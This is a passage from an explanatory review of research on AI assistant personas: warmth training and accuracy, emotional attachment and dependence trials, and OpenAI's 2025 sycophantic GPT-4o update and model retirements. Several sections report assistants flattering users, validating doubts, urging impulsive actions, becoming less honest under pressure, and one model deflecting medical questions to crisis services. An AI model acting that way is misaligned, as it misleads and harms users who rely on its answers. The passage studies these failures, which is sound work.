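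Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm, instead of training it to be, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. The word "can" in the published title's claim that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy allows for such variation. The preprint had a more categorical title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

### Is warmth the cause?

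Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that a fair comparison needs a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training data with more conversations (15,870) and fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Training on the unaltered replies made the models worse too. Llama, for example, lost 14 points in mathematics and 9 on common falsehoods. The researchers attribute the decline to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions, which can make a model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

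Their figures support this objection for the small models. On the trivia, common-falsehood and medical exam questions, the warm versions scored almost exactly the same on average as the versions with no change of tone, so warmth apparently added nothing to the damage from fine-tuning.

But the mismatch can't easily explain the cold models in the earlier study, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy. Model size may explain the difference, since small models may forget more when fine-tuned and Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison only on larger ones. They also used about a tenth as many conversations. The version with no change of tone kept ChatGPT's original replies, whereas the warm version used rewritten ones, so the two may differ in more than tone.

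Two other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself makes models less reliable. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. The model wasn't trained, so forgetting can't explain the drop. They also fine-tuned models on 4,803 examples that matched the test questions more closely. One version of each model was warm throughout, and the other had a tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm against false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the warm version of every model scored 9 to 23 points lower than the original. With varied tones, Llama lost 8 points and DeepSeek lost 6, but Qwen gained 20.

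This way of varying a persona requires no knowledge of the user's personality, because the tone depends on the question. It wasn't better at every task, since Llama lost 11 points in writing code and the warm versions did as well or better on common falsehoods and medical exam questions.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of emotion by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. The remarks did not consistently reduce accuracy more in the warm versions than in the originals. On trivia, they lowered the warm Llama's score by 5 points and the original's by 4, but they lowered the warm DeepSeek's score by 1 point and the original's by 4. Whether warmth reduces accuracy more for sad users may therefore depend on the model and the training data, although this comparison combines all four emotions and could hide an effect specific to sadness.

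Users' emotional remarks affected models' answers even without warmth training. The original Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering. But emotional remarks also made every model tested more honest under pressure. The same assistant may therefore give a distressed user a worse answer to a medical question but a franker answer to a different one.

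### Other personas and newer models

The effect of an agreeable persona also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 small and medium-sized open models. Agreeableness increased sycophancy markedly in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B but much less in Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. In some models the relationship was absent or reversed. A warm persona that is safe in one model may not be safe in another, so a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

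*FIGS* (2026) tests eight much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. In 390 of them the risk is sycophancy, and in the other 110 it is failing to validate a user who deserves it. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, but seven of the eight failed to validate users in no more than 5.5% of the relevant conversations.

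A prompt to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But across all the conversations, seven of them then failed significantly more often to validate users, and about half of these new failures were severe. A shorter accuracy prompt had the same side effect in three of the four models tested, and one that explicitly allowed warmth still had it in two.

The experiment shows that a simple instruction to be accurate can make an assistant too cold. The same user may need correction in one conversation and reassurance in the next, and a fixed cool setting would be wrong for the second. The experiment doesn't compare a warm persona with a cool one, so it can't show whether warmth training would make these newer models less accurate.

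## Emotional attachment and dependence

Emotional dependence on an assistant could harm people even if its answers were always correct. The same attachment might also comfort someone who has little other company. Whether a persona should vary by user therefore depends partly on who becomes attached to a humanlike assistant and whether the attachment benefits them.

### Attachment, dependence and problematic use

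Attachment is an emotional bond with the system. Psychologists took the idea from John Bowlby's work on infants and their caregivers. According to Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, Julian De Freitas applies the four usual signs of attachment to AI companions. People want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when it is unavailable, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. Users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model showed the second sign. But the last sign is healthy, so attachment isn't harmful in itself.

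A person is emotionally dependent on an AI system when they need it to cope with their feelings. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) distinguishes dependence from affection by how strongly a person relies on the conversations to manage distress and whether they still control their use. Time spent is a poor measure of dependence because, of two people who chat equally often, one may simply enjoy it while the other needs it to get through the day.

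Problematic use is addictive use that damages daily life. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) measured it with six statements, such as "I tried to reduce my use of [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful."

In practice, measures of attachment and dependence overlap. In Heng and Zhang's survey of 504 Chinese adults, scores for emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, so the two scales barely distinguished people who were fond of a chatbot from people who couldn't stop using one. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures emotional dependence with items such as "I regard this AI as my emotional companion", but a user could agree with that statement and still manage well without the AI.

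People may also understand dependence differently from the researchers who write scales to measure it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults on average disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales, and their own accounts of dependence did not fit some of these scales well. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) presents a newer questionnaire with high test–retest reliability. Across five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, higher scores were associated with loneliness and social anxiety, but also with positive wellbeing.

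### Four weeks of text and voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on whether the way people talk to a chatbot affects their loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, non-personal or personal). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

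The revised version of Fang and colleagues' paper reports no significant effects of either the mode or the type of conversation. The draft they released in March 2025 described voice chatbots as initially better than text for loneliness and dependence, with the advantage shrinking among heavy users. It also described personal conversations as slightly increasing loneliness while tending to reduce dependence. Many articles about the experiment still rely on the draft, but the researchers have dropped the result that would support the claim that a voice protects users.

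The null result doesn't rule out an effect of voice. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes could easily miss an effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, reported more dependence and problematic use. The draft also linked a stronger tendency to become attached to other people with greater loneliness at the end of the study, and prior use of companion chatbots with greater dependence.

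None of these links shows causation, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to heavy use, trust or a history with companion apps. People may chat more in a given month because they are lonely. People who depend on a chatbot will probably say they trust it, and those who had used companion apps may have been dependent before the experiment began. The links also correspond to b2, not b3, in the equation from the opening section.

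### A dial for relationship-seeking

A larger trial found clear effects of the persona itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot engaged in relationship-seeking behaviour, or conduct that invites a social bond. In this trial, it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

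The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, did this by changing the model's internal activity. Their model, Llama 3.1 70B, passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which they added to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

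To find the vector, the researchers generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding ones more likely. The number λ sets how much of the vector is added. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm and sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

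Prompting would have been simpler than steering, but users can override a prompt. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a check with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies remained coherent.

Turning up the dial made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from flattery, which a company could try to remove while keeping the warmth.

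### Less enjoyment, more distress

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to discuss UK policy. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session.

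The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, not with the model's ordinary behaviour. Where the researchers asked a question repeatedly, the figure is the average over the month.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
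| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liking the AI | +5.4 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Separation distress is the trial's main measure of attachment. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished.

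The researchers were particularly interested in the difference between liking an experience and wanting more of it, because the two can diverge in addiction. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as engagement with the relationship-seeking AI fell slightly and engagement with the other rose by about as much. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and it rose faster when the AI was more relationship-seeking.

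The evidence for that faster rise is weak (p = 0.045). Most of the increase came in the last week, when all participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine that 93% said they enjoyed. The approaching end of the trial can't explain the average difference of 6 points between the warm and cold settings, since the trial ended the same way for both.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing. 44% chose to do it, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). But goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold settings, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest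 AI. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI did not improve psychosocial health on average. The effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health, which combined wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and 0.04 (95% CI −0.02 to 0.10) on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. A warm persona could still have helped some people and harmed others by similar amounts, as in the second invented example in the opening section.

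### The peak near +0.5

More relationship-seeking did not always produce more attachment. Attachment, engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues described this with a curve of the form

Y = c0 + c1·λ + c2·λ² + c3·λ³

where c1 is positive and c2 and c3 are negative. Near zero, the c1 term dominates and the outcome rises with λ. At higher settings, the squared and cubed terms grow faster and pull it down again. The researchers compare this with the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims a childhood or shows too much emotion may put people off.

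The trial tested only five settings, so the peak's exact location is unclear, but it is somewhere in the moderate range, and ordinary assistants are already close to it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28, and newer models scored higher than older ones. Making such an assistant slightly warmer might therefore increase attachment more than making it much warmer.

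An average curve can also hide differences between people. Everyone might become most attached at about +0.5, in which case the same moderate reduction in warmth would suit anyone who wants less attachment. Alternatively, some people might peak at 0 and others at +1, with the average falling in between. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because each participant experienced only one setting.

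### Memory made little difference

The trial also tested a form of personalization. Half the participants talked to an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and their emotions, and instructions to use this information. The others talked to an AI that started afresh each day.

People easily noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for AIs without it. But it had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their psychosocial health. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Relationship-seeking had far larger effects on both. Even without memory, a relationship-seeking AI seemed 13 points more personalized than a relationship-avoiding one.

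This is only weak evidence against fitting a persona to the user. The summaries changed the information the AI had about a person, but not its level of warmth, which the researchers had set. The trial did not test a system that chooses λ for each user.

### One more person in 23

Kirk and colleagues estimated slopes for each participant's liking and wanting over the month. Liking was based on how likeable and engaging participants found the AI, and wanting on separation distress. They then grouped participants by whether each slope was positive or negative.

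| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. This is far from a diagnosis, since the group would include someone whose distress rose from 5 to 7 while their liking fell from 80 to 79. The statistical model also pulls each person's estimated slope towards the average, which was upward for distress, so people with unclear trends would tend to count as wanting the AI more.

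Relationship-seeking did make the pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues express this as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, about one more showed the pattern, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking AI and 21% with relationship-avoiding AI. So most of the people who showed it with relationship-seeking AI would probably have shown it with relationship-avoiding AI too.

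The estimate is also imprecise. The one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval from almost no additional people to one in 12.

Emotional conversations, compared with political ones, also had a number needed to harm of 23. For people who had both a warm AI and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither, it was 11. Kirk and colleagues say the effect strengthens considerably when the two occur together, but 11 is about what adding the two separate risks would give, since 1/23 + 1/23 is 1/11.5. The combination is riskier than either alone, but there is no sign here that a warm persona is especially harmful in emotional conversations.

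The profiles come from what happened during the month, so a company could not have used them at the start to identify who was at risk or to choose a persona. They suggest that people differ, though part of the difference is noise. They also don't show who would have been better off with a colder AI.

Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what they wanted from an AI and how they felt about humanlike AI, and divided them into Sceptics (44% across both trials) and Enthusiasts (56%). In the main analyses, they used these groups only to check that the results held after adjusting for them, which adds b2 to the equation but leaves out b3. Testing whether λ affects Enthusiasts more than Sceptics would be an obvious next step with the same data.

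### Is attachment anxiety a moderator?

Attachment anxiety is the most studied trait that might predict which users are vulnerable. Because it concerns relationships with people, researchers can measure it before someone has used a chatbot. A common questionnaire has six items on anxiety, such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner", and six on avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness.

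Anxious people seem to respond more strongly to chatbots. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 young adults who used ChatGPT regularly. Those with more attachment anxiety were more emotionally engaged with it, trusted it more and were more likely to change their behaviour on its suggestions. The study also linked attachment anxiety to greater dependence, but it measured dependence with a single item, "I worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks". Anxious people might agree with that because they worry more, even if they don't rely on ChatGPT more.

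Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found that among 361 people aged 18–24 or 48–54, those with more attachment anxiety were more likely to consider chatbots easier to interact with than humans. Loneliness predicted the same view only in the younger group, but the difference between the age groups was marginal.

Findings on attachment avoidance are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that more avoidant people trusted ChatGPT less, but *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with AI.

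Heng and Zhang directly tested whether attachment anxiety predicts problematic use more strongly among people who anthropomorphize AI. They report that it predicted problematic use among people with a strong anthropomorphic tendency (one standard deviation above average) but not among those with a weak one (one standard deviation below). This comparison leaves out the part of the link that runs through emotional attachment, but their published coefficients allow a calculation that includes it.

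| Anthropomorphic tendency | Direct link | Link through emotional attachment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The total link is about four times as strong among people who readily anthropomorphize AI as among those who don't. It still exists in the second group, so a company that protected only strong anthropomorphizers would probably miss some anxious users who are developing a problem.

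The survey has two larger problems. Its scale for anthropomorphic tendency includes statements such as "I think AI is alive", and everyone in the sample already used chatbots, so their scores, like other ratings made after use, may partly reflect that use. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that compulsive chatbot use leads people to see the chatbot as more alive and to become more anxious about their human relationships.

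*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) examines whether people come to depend on a companion that seems human because it satisfies their psychological needs. The indirect association between seeming human and dependence, through satisfied needs, was 0.13 among people with low attachment anxiety and 0.22 among people with high attachment anxiety. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying interaction excludes zero. This analysis was exploratory, and it found an association between satisfaction and dependence without showing that one causes the other. The same caution applies to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, where perceived humanlikeness accounted for part of the link between wanting company and reported social effects.

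These interactions are between two characteristics of the user, or between the user and their own perception of the AI, not between the user and the persona. Murphy, De Obeso and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the latter by having people talk to language models that mimicked different traits. Participants with anxiety felt a stronger connection to a model that mimicked anxiety, and extroverts to one that mimicked extroversion. The bond with a given persona therefore varied by user. But a stronger connection is not necessarily better, particularly for an anxious person at risk of dependence. As with overreliance, none of these studies measured the user's trait in advance and then randomly varied the persona's warmth. For dependence, such an experiment would need to last several months.

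### Relief from loneliness

There is also good evidence that companion chatbots make people feel better, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube. In a week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely after using the companion. They also underestimated how much it would help, so some people who would benefit may never try one.

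Kirk and colleagues likewise found that relationship-seeking AI left people in a slightly better mood than relationship-avoiding AI did (2.5 points out of 100), though the benefit faded over the month. A brief lift in mood can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change someone's score on a wellbeing questionnaire four weeks later.

In the same trial, people who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations may not have done harm, since people who had them for a month were doing about as well as people who had only a single session, while those who discussed politics for a month were doing better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time people could spend on something more beneficial. However, they didn't randomly assign people to the single-session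 trial, and they used a general-purpose model with no training for therapy.

The results over longer periods are less encouraging and less certain. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection, but feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later. Lonely people may therefore turn to chatbots, and some may become lonelier as a result, but Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

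Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found no direct link between usage and loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use mattered more. The researchers identified seven types of user, some of whom had gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. Like the profiles in Kirk's trial, these types describe people who were already using a chatbot.

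A colder persona can also hurt users emotionally. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people became distressed when a companion's reply fell short of their expectations. One of them had just revealed that his wife was cheating on him when the companion asked for his name. In Kirk's trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest AI felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

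## One standard character for everyone: risks and advantages

The same degree of warmth may encourage dependence in one user and seem cold to another, but a company with one default persona has to pick a single level for both. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. People respond differently to the same persona.
2. Any single persona will therefore suit some people worse than another persona would.
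3. This misfit has costs that matter.
4. A company can feasibly give those people something that suits them better.

### How well the premises hold up

People differ in how human they find the same chatbot and how much they trust it. There is much less evidence that changing the persona affects people differently, and the case for varying personas by user depends on that. The opposite reactions found in Brazil and Japan suggest that it does, but that finding is exploratory.

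A single persona can't match everyone's preferences, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that it must be worse for some people's wellbeing or decisions. The adolescents surveyed by Kim and colleagues disagreed about which chatbot they preferred, so either choice would have disappointed some of them. But even if people respond differently, one persona need not suit some of them badly. For example, the warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues tested reduced accuracy for users in general, though especially for sad ones.

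A standard character that suits a user poorly seems to do little harm on average, but it may do a lot of harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had almost no average effect on psychosocial health but came with slightly more signs of dependency. Too little warmth can also leave people without reassurance they deserve, as happened in *FIGS*.

A company can easily offer several personas, but matching them to users is harder. Even the best available predictors would mismatch about three users in ten, and users who choose for themselves may choose what they enjoy over what helps them.

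The argument also runs together two kinds of misfit. Suppose each user has an ideal level of warmth from 0 to 10, and misfit is the square of the distance between that level and the default. Then, for any group of users:

Average misfit = variance of the ideal levels + (default − average ideal level)²

The variance measures how much users differ, and it remains whatever single default the company chooses. The other term measures how far that default is from the best one, so the company can reduce it to zero by choosing better. If 90 users out of 100 have an ideal level of 4 and the other 10 have an ideal level of 8, the best single default is 4.4, with an average misfit of 1.44. A default of 6.8 raises the misfit to 7.2, but moving the default back to 4.4 would remove the extra 5.76, so only the remaining 1.44 is a reason to vary the persona.

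Both kinds of misfit appear in the history of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that was the default in ChatGPT until August 2025.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

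The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the company decides how much each one counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

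A new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if nobody intends this. The following table uses invented scores for two replies to a user who wants to spend their savings on a poor business idea.

| Invented reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if the main signal counts for 80% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

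Given the same two replies, training favours the honest one when the main signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering one when that share falls to 50%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, but it believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes may have contributed.

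A few of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. But the results were good in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. None of OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

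In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities.

The admission is true, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in April. The update's main problem was a bad default, which the company fixed by restoring a better one. A menu of personalities would not have prevented this, because users in the A/B test liked the flattering version and some people would probably have picked it, including some seeking advice about an impulsive decision.

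The episode is better evidence of how far one mistake can spread. A fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 harms 50,000 people out of 500 million. An A/B test may not detect this, because the average rating can rise while a few people are harmed. But having a single default allowed OpenAI to undo the change for everyone in about a day. If the company had trained hundreds of separate personas on the same ratings, it might have had to find and fix the flattery in each.

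### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

The next episode had more to do with differences between users. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default for all logged-in users (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). It replaced older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, with one system that switched automatically between quick and more deliberate answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users pushed back hard, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

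OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customize ChatGPT's tone.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, after giving 15 days' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were distressed enough to build their own versions of the model.

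OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it gave no absolute number. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is 500,000 people. The real number could be lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week, or higher, because the service has grown since.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose it, so if the figure covers all users, the share among subscribers must have been higher. For example, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even subscribers had to select the model themselves, and many people never change a default.

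The protests show that users preferred different models, but they are weaker evidence about personas because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities and how it divided up work, as well as in its manner. The people who complained were also those who minded most. Distress at losing a chatbot does not show that it was good for the person. Some of those who missed GPT-4o most may have been better off with a less agreeable assistant, although losing it suddenly could still have hurt them.

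That kind of hurt comes from the change itself. Someone who has used an assistant daily for a year has learned how it responds and may rely on it for comfort. If the company changes the default overnight, they lose something familiar, even if the new persona would have suited them equally well from the start. A company can reduce this hurt without giving each user a separate persona, by announcing the change in advance and keeping both versions available for a while.

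### A character tuned to average ratings

OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings points to a risk that could outlast any one faulty update. Users who frequently rate replies have more influence on the default than users who never do. In the example with ideal levels of warmth, suppose each of the 90 users who want a level of 4 rates one reply a month, while each of the 10 who want a level of 8 rates 20. The company receives 90 ratings from the larger group and 200 from the smaller one. If it sets the default by averaging users' ideal levels, counting each user once per rating, the default will be about 6.8, far from the 4.4 that would suit the users best.

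Counting each person once would fix this, but ratings would still record only how someone felt about a reply at that moment, which is a more basic problem. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up today and lose their money in six months. In Kirk's trial, a more relationship-seeking chatbot was more engaging but no more helpful, so tuning a persona for engagement would have made it warmer without making it more helpful. OpenAI said after the April update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help, but satisfaction may still be a poor guide for someone who is becoming dependent.

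Fitting the persona to each user would not remove the problem either, because a system that learned from one person's ratings could learn to flatter that person more precisely.

### Cultural values in the default

A default character also contains assumptions about how people should behave, and users who share those assumptions may not notice them. Suppose a 24-year-old asks whether to accept a job in another city when her parents want her to stay. A reply that begins "It's your life" puts her independence first, while one that begins by asking what her parents need puts family obligation first. An assistant could discuss both, but it still has to decide which to mention first and how much weight to give each.

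The same is true of manners. In some places a blunt correction shows respect, and in others a polite person would soften it. The developer's staff, the people who write or rate example answers, and the text in the training data all influence these choices, and some cultures are better represented among them than others. This argument is about how developers make a default, not how much the resulting values change what users believe or do.

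OpenAI said in 2025 that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to respect different values and experience, and that it was exploring "democratic feedback" to better reflect cultural values around the world. But a vote can't produce a neutral default. If 60% of users want the assistant to put independence first and 40% want it to put family first, the majority's view becomes everyone's default.

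Hidden values are harder for users to correct than an unsuitable tone or unwanted emojis. Someone who doesn't notice that the assistant always assumes they should put their career first has no reason to ask for anything else. Assigning values by country would be a crude remedy, because people in the same country also disagree about family and work. In the example of the job offer, an assistant with one standard character could ask the woman how much her parents' wishes matter to her instead of assuming the answer.

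### The same advice for millions of people

When millions of people consult the same assistant, many of them can get the same wrong answer. Suppose a million people need advice about the same kind of loan. If each asks a different human adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100,000 people will get bad advice. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, with a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number is also 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all million do.

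Bad advice is also harder to notice when everyone receives it. Two friends who use the same assistant may take their agreement as confirmation. If they used different advisers, they may disagree, which would give both a reason to check.

Good advice can lose value when everybody follows it. A striking opening for a job application stops being striking when half the applicants use it. People who read the same assistant's prose every day may also begin to write like it, and those whose usual style is far from the default could lose the most.

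Real assistants don't give everyone identical answers, because users ask in different words and the models' answers vary somewhat at random. People can also use products from several companies, though this adds less variety if the companies' characters become more alike. Kirk and colleagues found that newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking than older ones, so companies seem to be moving in the same direction on at least this trait.

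Varying the persona would do little to prevent shared mistakes. Cheerful and formal versions of the same model could recommend the same unsuitable loan, and the difference in tone might make the recommendations seem independent. To get a real second opinion, a user would need a different model or source of information. Persona settings could do more to preserve variety in style.

### The case for one character

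The strongest practical reason for having one character is that it is easier to test. If a company lets users set five traits, such as warmth and humour, at three levels each, there are 243 possible personas. Testing each one on the 500 conversations in *FIGS* would take 121,500 conversations. The company would need to repeat this when it changed models, because an agreeable persona can make one model sycophantic and leave another almost unchanged. Testing only the extremes and a random sample of the rest would reduce the work, but it might miss a harmful combination, such as high warmth with high confidence, whose traits look safe when tested separately.

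After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, as it does other safety risks, and add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. This rule is much easier to apply to one default persona than to hundreds that change as people use them.

A single character also makes an assistant's behaviour easier to explain and its developer easier to hold to account. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a public description of intended behaviour helps people tell whether something is a bug or a feature. If an assistant encourages a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a journalist or regulator can ask the default character the same question and see whether it gives the same advice. If the persona had adapted to one person over a year, they might never reproduce the reply, and the developer could blame the user's own settings.

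A common default should also let people know what to expect, but only if it stays the same. OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational on January 22, 2026, made its tone more measured on February 10, and cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" on March 16. When the company retired GPT-5.1 that March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models, so a user could return to a long conversation the next day and find a somewhat different character.

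A default persona that doesn't encourage dependence protects vulnerable people without requiring them to identify themselves. A company that gave a cooler persona only to lonely or anxious users would first have to ask people about these feelings or infer them from conversations. Some people would refuse to answer, and others wouldn't realize the question described them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section applies to everyone, and neither users nor developers can switch it off.

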